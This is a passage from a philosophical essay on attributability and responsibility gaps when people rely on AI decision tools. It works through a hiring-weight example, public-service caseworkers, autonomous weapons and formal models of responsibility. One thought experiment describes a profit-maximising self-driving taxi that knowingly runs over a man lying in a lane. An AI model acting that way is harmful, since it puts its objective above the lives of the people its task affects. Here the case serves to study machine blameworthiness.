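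A person who can overrule a tool has not necessarily endorsed its values. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that someone may have the power to override a system, be encouraged to use that power, and answer for the outcome, yet still adopt the machine's terms for the decision. Walton adds that a good track record makes this more likely, because it is reasonable to check a reliable system less often.

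### A ranking of two candidates

According to Zeiser, an attributability gap occurs when a decision tool's values significantly influence the outcome and the operator using it has not endorsed those values. Both conditions are necessary. A simplified version of Susan's tool illustrates them.

Suppose the tool scores each applicant out of 10 for skill and for continuity, meaning an unbroken work history. It multiplies the skill score by a weight w and the continuity score by 1 − w, then adds the results. Two applicants are left.

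| | Skill | Continuity | Total if w = 0.7 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Candidate B | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

A's total is 9w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 5w. B's is 7w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − w. A therefore wins when

4 + 5w > 8 − w,

which means that w must be greater than 2/3. A leads by two points on skill and B leads by four on continuity, so A should get the job only if a point of skill is worth more than two points of continuity. Nothing in either application settles whether it is.

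In each of the following cases, the tool uses a weight of 0.7, A gets the job, and B would probably receive the same rejection letter. If Susan would have chosen 0.5, she hires A on a judgement that she would reject. If she would have chosen 0.7 but never learned the weight, there is still a gap on Zeiser's view, because the agreement is a coincidence. If she knew the weight and thought it right for this job, there is no gap.

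Zeiser does not say how much influence counts as significant, but one possible test is whether a different weight would change the choice. An applicant with 9 for both skill and continuity would beat B whatever the weight, so Susan's ignorance of it would make no difference to that choice. The weight matters when one candidate is better on skill and the other on continuity, especially when their totals are close. The same tool, used by the same person, can therefore produce an attributability gap in one decision but not in another.

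To endorse the choice of A over B, she needs to know that the tool counts skill as more than twice as important as continuity, though she doesn't need the exact figure. Knowing only that skill "counts for more" isn't enough, because that would also be true if skill had a weight of 0.6, and B would then win.

### Showing the values, setting them or leaving them out

Zeiser considers three ways to prevent the gap. A developer could show the operator the tool's values so that she can endorse them, let her set them herself, or build a tool that leaves value judgements to her.

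For a tool with a single weight, the developer could print "skill 70%, continuity 30%" beside the ranking, but Susan would also have to know what "continuity" measures. Suppose A scored only 4 because she spent three years caring for her father. A developer who thought such breaks should count for less might have given her 7, and she would then beat B at any weight above one third. If the tool weighted skill and continuity equally, Susan could see the weights, approve of them, and still reject A because of a penalty she had never considered.

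In *Value-Centric AI*, Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem "opacity of values", which can exist even when people understand how the technology works. Their example is a productivity assistant that favours uninterrupted individual work over meetings, so its calendar suggestions also convey a view of what good work is.

More complex tools may have no list of weights to inspect. Explanation methods can indicate which details affected an output, but not whether those details should have mattered. Some of the physicians whose past decisions trained the breast cancer program may have cared most about survival, and others about side effects. A doctor who sees a high score for one therapy can't tell which concern it reflects. Even a perfect explanation helps only a user who agrees with what she learns. Zeiser distinguishes a tool that gets its facts wrong from one that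 gets them right but weighs them differently than its user would. In the second case, the user can follow or override the recommendation, but she can't honestly endorse it.

Letting the operator set the tool's values deals with disagreement. Rosalind McDougall proposed "value-flexible" medical software in 2019 so that treatment recommendations could reflect what the patient cares about. Zeiser applies the idea to decision-makers, but notes that it protects different people in the two cases. He also draws on the legal scholar Michal Gal, who distinguishes software assistants that carry out preferences the user states, those that offer a menu, and those that predict preferences from the user's data. Only stated or selected preferences help much with authorship. A tool that inferred Susan's weights from her past hires might reproduce her habits accurately, including ones she would disown if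 she saw them written down.

A slider also covers only the choices the developer exposed. Susan could set the weight for continuity and still have no say in how the tool scores a year spent caring for a parent. She could also move the slider until her favourite came out on top, then use the weight to justify a choice she had already made. Two recruiters at the same company could set it differently, so one would hire A and the other B.

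If the tool left out the totals and showed only 9 and 4 for A, and 7 and 8 for B, Susan would have to compare the scores herself. The final judgement would then be hers, but the scores would still reflect the developer's view of what skill and continuity are. Zeiser thinks a tool's built-in values affect authorship even when they concern only evidence. How sure a person wants to be before she acts, and how carefully she checks that her decision won't disadvantage a marginalised group, show what sort of decision-maker she is. A doctor who relies on a classifier leaves part of this to the tool. Removing the totals would also make the tool less useful to Susan, who turned to it because she had too many applications to weigh one by one.

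### Borrowed judgements

People relied on others' value judgements long before software. A doctor who follows a clinical guideline relies on a panel's judgement about which benefits justify which side effects, and she could not practise if she had to repeat the panel's work. If her prescription is still her own decision, it is fair to ask why Susan's ranking should be different.

Zeiser accepts that such borrowing is practically unavoidable. But he replies that machine learning involves value judgements at many steps, and that developers often make them by intuition, without a recognised method. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who compared some of this work to a "dark art". *When No One Owns the Judgment* cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that is consistent with this. When people work with an AI system, it may have little influence on their overall direction but more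 on detailed requirements and small decisions, which they do not always recognise. A doctor who follows a guideline, by contrast, knows that she is doing so.

This reply shows a difference of degree. The pathologists who disagreed about tumours in rats' livers also made judgements that nobody who later used their findings could see, without any software. Some guidelines give few reasons, and a software company could publish a full account of its choices. It seems better to admit that attributability gaps occur outside computing too. They differ in whether the person relying on a judgement can find and dispute it, and in how much depends on it. Zeiser says that a gap is a problem only to the extent that a human author matters for the decision.

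### Values that belong to an office

A more serious objection is that many people are not supposed to decide by their own values. A benefits officer who gave money to the claimants she admired would be doing her job badly, even if the decisions were fully attributable to her.

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses public employment services, where software predicts a jobseeker's chances and recommends help such as a funded course. A caseworker makes the final decision, but politicians or senior officials choose the goals. If caseworkers could overrule the software freely, those politicians or officials would have no control over which goals the service pursued.

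Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated the problem with 506 records from a standard dataset on Boston housing. A program had to predict whether house prices were above the median, while keeping its predictions from depending on two sensitive features, the proportion of Black residents and the property tax rate. Weights of 0.5 and 0.25 set how much each of these aims counted. A wide range of other weights would have given the same decisions in all but 1% of cases. The researchers conclude that an official who changes only a few recommendations can obscure the values her superiors intended. In a further simulation, officials shared the intended values but applied them separately to two parts of the population. Compared with a single central policy, they did slightly better overall on one sensitive feature and slightly worse on the other.

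No caseworkers took part, and house prices are very different from unemployment. The first result is also partly reassuring, because if many different weights lead to almost the same decisions, the exact weights matter only in a few close cases, like the choice between A and B.

As the objection says, endorsing a value can't mean privately approving of it. But someone can accept a value as her reason for deciding because her role requires it. Zeiser's Susan already judges on behalf of her company, and her decisions express her character as a recruiter. A judge who thinks a sentencing law is too harsh may still apply it faithfully, and explain the sentence by saying that the legislature settled the matter and her job is to carry out its choice. This differs from following a number because the judge knows what the legislature decided, and the legislature did decide it.

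Susan's company may never have endorsed the weight of 0.7 that its hiring software gives to a broken work history. If the directors had discussed how much a broken work history should count and settled on 0.7, she could apply the figure as company policy, whatever she thought of it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* observes that an executive may have exercised authority over automated decisions earlier, by approving the objectives and thresholds. An executive who bought the software after a presentation about its accuracy has approved neither. If an engineer at the developer chose 0.7 because it best matched the company's past hiring, Susan has no company policy to apply.

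For people in official roles, what matters most is whether someone with the authority to choose the value chose it knowingly. Richter and colleagues recommend that organisations identify likely trade-offs early and define who has the authority to resolve them. The same reasoning counts against giving staff in public offices sliders to set a tool's weights, because a caseworker who sets her own closes the attributability gap by making a decision that belonged to someone else.

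### Partial endorsement, and tools that shape their users

Hardly anyone understands a tool completely or agrees with all of it. Susan might accept a penalty for gaps when she hires an air traffic controller but think it silly for a trainee. Zeiser allows that attributability comes in degrees, which depend on how much the operator understands and how closely her values match the tool's. A critic could rightly object that, for tools as a whole, the gap is either everywhere or nowhere if everyone falls short to some extent. But single decisions can have clearer answers. If Susan knows that the weight is between 0.7 and 0.8 and approves of anything in that range, she has endorsed the preference for A over B, even though she doesn't know the exact weight.

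Endorsement may also have more than one dimension. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories of autonomy need to separate two forms of endorsement that both contribute to autonomy. Some of the theories she discusses focus on whether people consider a desire a reason for action, and others on whether they feel alienated from it. A recruiter could think a penalty for career breaks was justified and still feel that it was out of character for her each time she applied it. It is not obvious where she would fall on a single scale from "not endorsed" to "fully endorsed".

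A user's approval of a tool is harder to assess when the tool has influenced the values behind that approval. Susan might work with the ranking for two years, see few applicants with gaps near the top, and come to feel that gaps are unprofessional. When the company finally shows her the weights, she sincerely approves of them. Richter and colleagues describe this kind of feedback, in which a system's outputs influence people's expectations and later judgements, and people then take the results as evidence for the patterns the system produced. If the company has hired mainly people with unbroken careers, most of its successful employees will have unbroken careers too.

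The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a disagreement about whether it matters where a person's attitudes came from. On accounts like Frankfurt's and Watson's, it doesn't matter as long as the action fits the person's present point of view. Other philosophers think that if someone's education destroyed her ability to question her own attitudes, the people who programmed her would be governing her. Fischer and Ravizza also hold that responsibility depends on the past.

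The origin of a value can't settle on its own whether someone endorses it, because everyone gets their values from somewhere. A recruiter who learned to distrust career gaps from a ranking tool is in much the same position as one who learned it from her first boss. It is more useful to ask whether she can still question the value. If she would change her mind when shown that people with career breaks did just as well in the job, her approval seems to be her own. An organisation that wanted better evidence could ask recruiters to write down how much weight they give each criterion before they see a ranking.

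Susan's responsibility does not excuse whoever influenced her. Frankfurt imagines that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. That person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light are both fully responsible for the light going on.

### Why it matters who decides

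In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that who makes a decision sometimes matters even when the decision is correct. In some cases, she holds, a decision by a non-human entity "would itself be an injustice", even if human experts agreed with it. On this view, it may matter whose values picked candidate A even if A really is the better candidate.

Susienka's argument relies on what Stephen Darwall in 1977 called recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, she thinks this respect requires somebody to appreciate what the decision means for that particular person, endorse it as their own and take responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, software can't bear it because it lacks self-consciousness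 and doesn't share human vulnerability. A judge who merely passes on the software's conclusion doesn't bear it either, and this failure is worse than a stranger's would be because the judge's role already includes duties to the defendant.

Susienka thinks a judge who has to impose a harsh penalty on the person in front of her has a reason to keep asking whether the law is right. Susienka fears that if judges stop making such decisions, they will ask this less often, and citizens in general will feel less responsible for how their society treats people.

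A person can endorse a tool's values without bearing the moral weight of a decision, or bear that weight without endorsing the values. A judge could study a risk tool, agree with every trade-off in it, and then sentence forty people in a morning without thinking about any of them. The sentences would express her values, but she would not have borne their weight. Another judge might agonise over a sentence while relying on a score whose values she had never seen. The attributability gap would remain even though she had borne the weight.

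One objection is that a court that used the same software for every defendant would be treating them all as equals. Susienka replies that the court would treat them alike without anyone recognising them as people of equal worth. Another objection is that a human could review the output and override it when necessary. She doubts reviewers would override it often, and quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that they may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they only partly control.

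Some of Susienka's supporting claims are too strong. She says that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, but a doctor's experience also comes from other patients, and nobody thinks it worthless. She also doesn't establish how many mistakes are worth accepting to have a human decide. A patient might reasonably prefer software that finds his cancer to a compassionate doctor who misses it. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone from a group with a history of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge. Her argument still supports the more modest claim that something of value is lost when AI decides, and that the public should discuss the loss before accepting it.

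The argument mainly concerns decisions about liberty, health and relationships, so it probably doesn't cover Susan's ranking of job candidates. The case for authorship in hiring is more practical. If Susan has endorsed the tool's weights, she can tell B why A got the job, and she is more likely to notice when the weights don't suit a vacancy.

### From an attributability gap to an accountability gap

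An attributability gap can exist on its own when a company has agreed in advance to take the blame, an arrangement Zeiser mentions as "blank check responsibility". Zheng, in *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore*, defends a similar separation for implicit bias. She proposes that people stop asking whether a bias really belongs to the person who acted on it, and instead give that person a share of the work of compensating victims and changing policies. Whether that person also deserves blame is a separate question. Similarly, Susan might have to reopen B's application and help correct the tool, even though the tool's weighting was never her own.

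An accountability gap can also arise when someone has endorsed the tool's values. Suppose Susan sets the weights herself after careful thought, but an unforeseeable fault swaps two applicants' files and the better candidate is rejected. The values behind the decision are hers, but nobody deserves blame for the rejection. Many people would still expect the company to put things right. If it had gone out of business by the time anyone noticed, nobody would be left to hold to account.

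The two gaps are connected because endorsing a value requires knowing about it, and blame usually requires knowledge too. If Susan had endorsed the penalty for career breaks, she could not plead ignorance of it. Because she did not, she may have that excuse. Her company may say that it relied on the developer's assurances, and the engineer may say that he fitted the weights to past data without knowing how the client would use the scores. Some of these excuses may be poor, but each is available only because nobody knowingly adopted the penalty.

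Public attitudes may widen the accountability gap. In four studies, *Consequences of attributing discrimination to implicit vs. explicit bias* found that people hold a discriminator less accountable when they are told the cause was an implicit attitude rather than an explicit one. *Does shared group membership shape judgments of accountability for gender-based discrimination* found the same effect for gender discrimination in four more studies, among both women and men. People might be similarly lenient towards a recruiter who blames her software, though neither paper tested this.

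An organisation that dislikes this uncertainty can record who contributed what and name one person as responsible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* notes that such records are useful evidence but cannot determine who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm. They can show that Susan approved the ranking, but not that she is responsible for it. Walton thinks a person is being made a scapegoat, rather than held responsible, if she never exercised judgement over the terms of the decision. Susan never had the chance to decide how much a career break should count against someone.

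## The argument that no one is responsible

Susan, her company and the engineer who fitted the weights each have an excuse. If all three excuses are good, an applicant who lost the job because of a career break has nobody to blame. Philosophers first raised this worry about machines that act on their own. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do, so it would be wrong to hold either responsible. He thought society would have to live with this because giving up such machines was unrealistic. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and took it as a reason not to use them.

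### The premises

The reasoning that Matthias and Sparrow share has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. Nobody who built, bought or used the machine had enough of both.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Someone ought to be responsible.
5. So there is a responsibility gap.

Nobody is responsible for an earthquake, but that isn't an accountability gap, because nobody ought to be. The argument therefore also depends on the fourth premise, that someone ought to be responsible for the decision.

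Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe how Sparrow defends the claim about knowledge and control. A weapon that learns from experience may make decisions that reflect its surroundings as much as its original program, so its programmers cannot control or predict them. A commander's orders still influence the weapon, but they no longer determine which targets it selects. Sparrow thinks such a machine is autonomous enough to excuse the people around it, but not enough to be responsible itself.

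A person who uses a decision tool still makes the final decision, which mainly affects the premise about knowledge and control. Susan can refuse any recommendation, so she controls each rejection in a way that Sparrow's commander does not control each target. But she may not know enough to use that control well. Many tools also stop learning before anyone uses them, so a weight of 0.7 stays at 0.7 until the next update, and an engineer could look it up. So for decision tools, the argument depends largely on whether people have a good excuse for not knowing what somebody could have found out.

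On one definition, a decision tool cannot create a responsibility gap. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) adopts Johannes Himmelreich's account, in which a gap begins when a "merely minimal agent" does something for which a human would have been responsible. Such an agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible. Susan is not a minimal agent, and she rejects the applicants herself, so her case has no gap on this account. But Himmelreich meant to describe only one type of gap.

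### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and think Matthias described only the gap in culpability. This gap arises when people act wrongly but all have legitimate excuses. Their example is a crash involving a partly automated car. One company made the car, another its digital systems and a third its machine learning. Other drivers supplied data, and public agencies set standards and licensed the driver. The crash was avoidable, yet no single person could have predicted or prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that such gaps will weaken people's incentive to take care, leave victims without compensation and encourage the public to look for a scapegoat.

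A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on a deep-learning system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it. This gap can exist even if nobody has done anything wrong and the patient only wants to understand.

The gap in public accountability concerns officials, who owe explanations to what Bovens calls a forum. Caseworkers used to have considerable discretion over individual claims, but software moves much of it to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who worked on American states' welfare systems and could not or would not explain why the systems had failed.

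Active responsibility is a duty to prevent harm and promote good in the future, and people may fail to recognise it or be unable to fulfil it. A manager at a technology company may believe that her products benefit the public and that their effect on users' privacy is not her concern. Soldiers may know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or the ability to resist superiors who want them to misuse it.

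The excuses that Susan, her company and the engineer offer mainly concern culpability. If a court rejected one of them and ordered compensation, the applicant might still never learn why the tool had ranked him fortieth. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that organisations produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning, because of the problem of many hands.

### Whether anyone knew enough and controlled enough

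Many critics think that the people around a machine have more knowledge and control than the argument allows. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he could have decided not to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, extend this reasoning to cases where one party does the harm and another is to blame. In their example, a factory machine fails and injures a worker. The staff who run the plant have an excuse, because checking the safety measures was not their job. The safety officers and managers who neglected those measures are to blame, even if they were nowhere near the accident. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), by the same two philosophers, lists designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as possible targets of such indirect blame.

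Himmelreich argues that a commander can control the risk of harm from an autonomous weapon even without controlling the harm itself. This seems right, and it applies to Susan too. She can tell that relying on weights she has never examined makes some wrongful rejections likely, even if she can't tell which good applicants the tool will reject. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap.

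Heather Roff, who shares Sparrow's view of weapons, accepts that programmers have a duty of care and may be partly responsible if they neglect it. But she thinks they can be held responsible for a wrongful act only if they knew, to some degree, that it would occur. If this means foreseeing the particular act, it is too demanding. A drunk driver can be responsible for hitting someone without having known that he would, because we ordinarily judge negligence by what a person should have foreseen.

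A better defence of the premise is that we can find someone to blame by looking further back only if someone was at fault earlier. Even if the engineers tested a tool thoroughly, the company checked it and the recruiter reviewed a sample of its rejections, it could still harm somebody through a flaw that none of them had reason to suspect. Munch and colleagues add that if whoever chose a decision procedure were always fully responsible for its later decisions, it would be puzzling that so many people believe in gaps. This argument is weak, since many people could be mistaken.

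The premise therefore holds only in cases where everyone took proper care. Matthias wanted to draw a conclusion about a whole class of machines, which would require the premise to hold for all of them.

### Whether responsibility requires knowledge and control

Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh avoid the gap in a different way, which Oimann and Tollon connect to a dispute that began with Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person, such as whether she could have done otherwise, settle whether she is responsible, and so whether others may blame her. Strawson reversed this order, arguing that our practice of holding people responsible, through attitudes such as resentment, makes them responsible.

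Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by the language they used. Sparrow and Roff start from facts about the person and believe in gaps. Himmelreich, John Danaher and Steven Kraaijeveld also start from such facts but, as Oimann and Tollon read them, doubt that there is a gap. Tigard and Coeckelbergh start from the practice of holding people responsible and see no gap. Tigard emphasises that this practice is flexible and includes demanding answers as well as blaming. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from the practice and believes in gaps. They think this explains why the two camps rarely engage with each other. The sorting is delicate, though. Danaher relies heavily on psychological evidence about blame, but they count him, like Sparrow, as starting from facts about the person because both say that responsibility depends on having the right capacities.

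If Tigard is right, a new technology may change how we hold people responsible without creating a gap in responsibility. The obvious objection is that toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to blame them. Defenders of the view usually reply that blame must also be fitting. But blaming a toddler is unfitting because she understands and controls so little, so the reply brings back much of the original requirement of knowledge and control. Practices can differ in how much of each they require, but it is hard to imagine a fair one that ignored both.

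### Whether a machine could be responsible

Altehenger and colleagues reject the premise that machines cannot be responsible. They compare Travis, a human taxi driver, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi. Both want only to maximise profit. Travis finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. Nobody is watching and stopping would take time, so he runs the man over. Tesber, with the same information, does the same. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to morality, Tesber is too. They analyse this indifference as the lack of certain desires, such as a desire to do what is right, and think that a machine's behaviour can literally show such a lack.

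A stone lacks those desires too, so the argument also requires Tesber to have goals and act on them. That may be plausible for a taxi that plans its route around a profit target, but it is much less plausible for Susan's tool, which multiplies two scores by fixed weights and adds the results.

Blaming a machine could still be worthwhile. Altehenger and colleagues say that it can express protest, show commitment to a norm and start a conversation among people about what happened. But they are discussing only attributability, not punishment or a duty to explain. Christian List and others have argued that AI systems can be responsible in much the same way as companies. But a company has money to pay a victim and officers who can appear before a court. If an applicant learned that the ranking software was to blame, the software would have no money to pay them and no officers to appear.

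### Whether someone ought to be responsible

Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think we can treat AI the same way. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their view, a society should reduce both the total risk from a technology and the risk to each person, and set its tolerance for failure as low as technologically feasible. If it does, the remaining accidents leave a gap in culpability that is not a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while people still dispute whether anyone can establish similar standards for AI.

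Sparrow supports the premise by noting that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would be charged with war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this "the anthropomorphic mistake". They say a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and we don't think blame is missing when a young child causes harm. Danaher argued that people will still want to punish someone for harm done by robots and will find no suitable target. In reply, Kraaijeveld similarly doubts that a desire for retribution is a reliable guide to who deserves it.

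The comparison with a human is more reasonable for decision tools, because a human makes the decision. An employer also owes applicants fair treatment whether or not it uses software. But if that duty is why someone ought to be responsible for an unfair rejection, it is also a reason to hold the employer responsible. Reasons for thinking that someone ought to be responsible often help identify who is.

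Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a more radical objection, that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although there is no human whom anyone can blame. They then argue as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
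3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to assign it.
4. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign.

Strictly, the argument also needs the assumption that the machine can't take the blame itself. The principle that reasons imply ability is more controversial, because a bankrupt borrower seems to have a reason to repay a friend even though he can't. The argument also works only against its own definition of a gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to attribute and how much robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. This concept is coherent because theories and intuitions can disagree, although a mismatch might show only that one of them is wrong.

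### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would rather discuss "control gaps". They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap if its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap because drink has weakened this ability so much that he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober driver dazzled by the sun may cause an equally terrible accident without having a control gap. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people. The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps.

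Susan plausibly has a control gap when she signs rankings that she cannot assess. Her company could act on this diagnosis before the tool harmed anyone, and without deciding whom to blame. The diagnosis is less useful to an applicant the company has already rejected. He wants to know who will answer for the rejection, and hearing that the process was too risky doesn't tell him.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to find out who is to blame, and a control misalignment exists when control is poorly distributed. Susan's case could involve both. If her company and the developer each kept their records private and blamed the other, the applicant would face an epistemic gap. If only the engineer could change the weights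 and only Susan knew what the job required, control would be misaligned. Disclosing the records would solve the epistemic problem but would not change the weights.

### Gaps and diffusion in a sequence of decisions

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give an exact definition of a gap for people who act in a fixed order, each knowing the earlier choices. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the choices of n people, and let γ be a formula that is true when the outcome is acceptable. Person i is responsible for a bad outcome if γ is false and, given the choices already made before her turn,

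∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ.

A person is responsible for a bad outcome if she had an option that would have guaranteed an acceptable one whatever the people after her did. A procedure has a gap if some bad outcome leaves nobody responsible, and diffusion if some bad outcome leaves more than one person responsible.

Their example of a gap comes from American states where a death row prisoner can escape execution only if a clemency board and then the governor support him. Suppose the prisoner is innocent.

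| Board | Governor | Outcome | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Grants clemency | Prisoner lives | No bad outcome |
| Supports | Refuses | Execution | Governor |
| Opposes | Cannot grant it | Execution | Nobody |

When the board opposes clemency, it is not responsible for the prisoner's death, because the governor might have refused clemency even with the board's support. The governor isn't responsible either, because he had no power to overrule the board.

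Diffusion of responsibility can occur when two factories share a river and the fish die only if both pollute it. If both do, each is responsible, because each could have saved the fish by not polluting. Jiang and Naumov worry that each factory will then blame the other.

Hiring can have either structure. If a good applicant needs approval from a screener and then from Susan, and the screener turns him down, nobody is responsible under this definition. If he is rejected only when both turn him down, both are responsible. A company that let Susan accept applicants the screener had rejected would therefore replace a responsibility gap with diffusion of responsibility.

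Most people would blame a board that refused to help a man it had good reason to think innocent, so the definition seems too narrow. Jiang and Naumov mention an alternative on which a party is responsible if its action guaranteed the bad outcome, which would make the board responsible and remove the gap. They also take the requirement that a person could have done otherwise from Frankfurt, who stated it in order to reject it. Their definition leaves out what the board knew about the prisoner's innocence. The definition is most useful for finding points in a procedure where nobody has the power to ensure a good result, although they prove that checking for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general.

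### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which, once AI agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. Each person or AI agent receives a share of responsibility for a type of outcome, and the shares must satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: an agent has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome. The name refers here to causation and has nothing to do with an agent's values.
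2. Foreseeability Bound: an agent's share is no greater than the probability it could have assigned to the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
3. Non-Vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns a loop of n agents, some human and some artificial, who react to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure how far each AI agent acts outside human approval and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply the two numbers. Let Λ be the lowest result in the loop. They argue that for some outcomes only the agents in the loop make a causal difference, and that none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, their shares can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible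 when

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

With three agents, the threshold is two thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each agent's share of the responsibility is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody. The proof does not use Non-Vacuity.

A critic can reject any of the other three axioms. Completeness rules out blameless accidents by assumption. It also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity that people divide, whereas two people may both be fully responsible for the same thing. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom on which the shares need only add up to some lower total. If that total were a half, the threshold for three agents would rise to five sixths. But the weaker axiom still assumes a fixed amount to divide.

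The Foreseeability Bound is even harder to accept. Someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger can foresee only a one-in-six chance of a death, but is fully to blame if the stranger dies. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the impossibility disappears if Attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as some Ubuntu and Confucian traditions would allow.

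The proof also has a problem. It concludes that agents cannot foresee the outcome with high probability because they have limited information about one another. But someone who knows only that a system rejects 95% of applicants can foresee a rejection with a probability of 0.95. A bound in the appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final result leaves it out without justification. The authors also ran simulations of 3,000 artificial groups, but they acknowledge that these test only whether the model is consistent with itself.

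Even if the theorem were sound, it would not cover many decision tools. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that it does not apply when people review a system's outputs and the system doesn't react to the reviewers within the same decision cycle. One of their invented examples does have a feedback loop, between a diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and a physician, but its Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold.

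### Whether gaps are always bad

Some philosophers accept that gaps exist and welcome a few of them. Danaher, whose later work Munch and colleagues discuss, starts from tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and a person must sacrifice one. Whatever she does, she may keep wondering whether it was right. He suggests that handing such choices to machines could reduce the moral and psychological burden on people.

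Munch and colleagues think gaps can be good even when nobody faces a tragic choice or feels any distress. They imagine a government that plans to give money to people of modest means and can have the applications processed either by human officials or by a system that decides alone. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, and each mistake would deprive someone of money they were owed. If officials decided, somebody would be responsible for the mistakes. Munch and colleagues argue that this is a reason to choose the system as well as the obvious reason to choose the officials.

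Munch and colleagues rely on Victor Tadros's view that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. They think this is true even when it brings no punishment or guilt. In their example, two girls, Anna and Dora, have been in a fight. One attacked wrongfully and the other defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which. Anna's parent still has reason to hope that Anna was not the attacker. If wrongdoing makes the wrongdoer's life go worse, a government that can spare its officials this harm has some reason to do so, though Munch and colleagues allow that other reasons may outweigh it.

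One objection is that officials would also lose the chance to do good. Munch and colleagues reply with an example of two recruiters. One makes two correct decisions. The other makes three correct decisions and one wrong one, because of racial prejudice. If right and wrong decisions counted equally, the two records would be equally good, but most of us would rather have the first. That preference may come from the prejudice rather than the mistake, which makes the example less convincing. An official who misreads a form has done nothing comparable. Many mistakes in a benefits office are probably innocent in this way, and they probably do not make an official's life morally worse.

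Another objection is that taking work away from people for their own good would be paternalistic. Munch and colleagues answer that this would only show that people's own good should not be a decisive reason. The claimants' interests seem more important. Someone who doesn't receive money he is owed wants an explanation and a remedy, and sparing an official's conscience leaves him without either unless the government provides them another way.

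The argument also applies only when the system decides alone. A common way to avoid gaps is to have an official check the system's decisions and correct its mistakes. This restores the burden that Munch and colleagues want to remove, and the official may become what Yeung called a "moral crumple zone".

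## When the operator cannot understand the tool's reasoning

An official who checks a system's decisions can correct only the mistakes she notices, and many are hard to notice without knowing why the system decided as it did. A tool is opaque when its operator cannot find out or understand the reasons for its output. Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity can all make a tool opaque, and blame depends partly on which of them is the cause.

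### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

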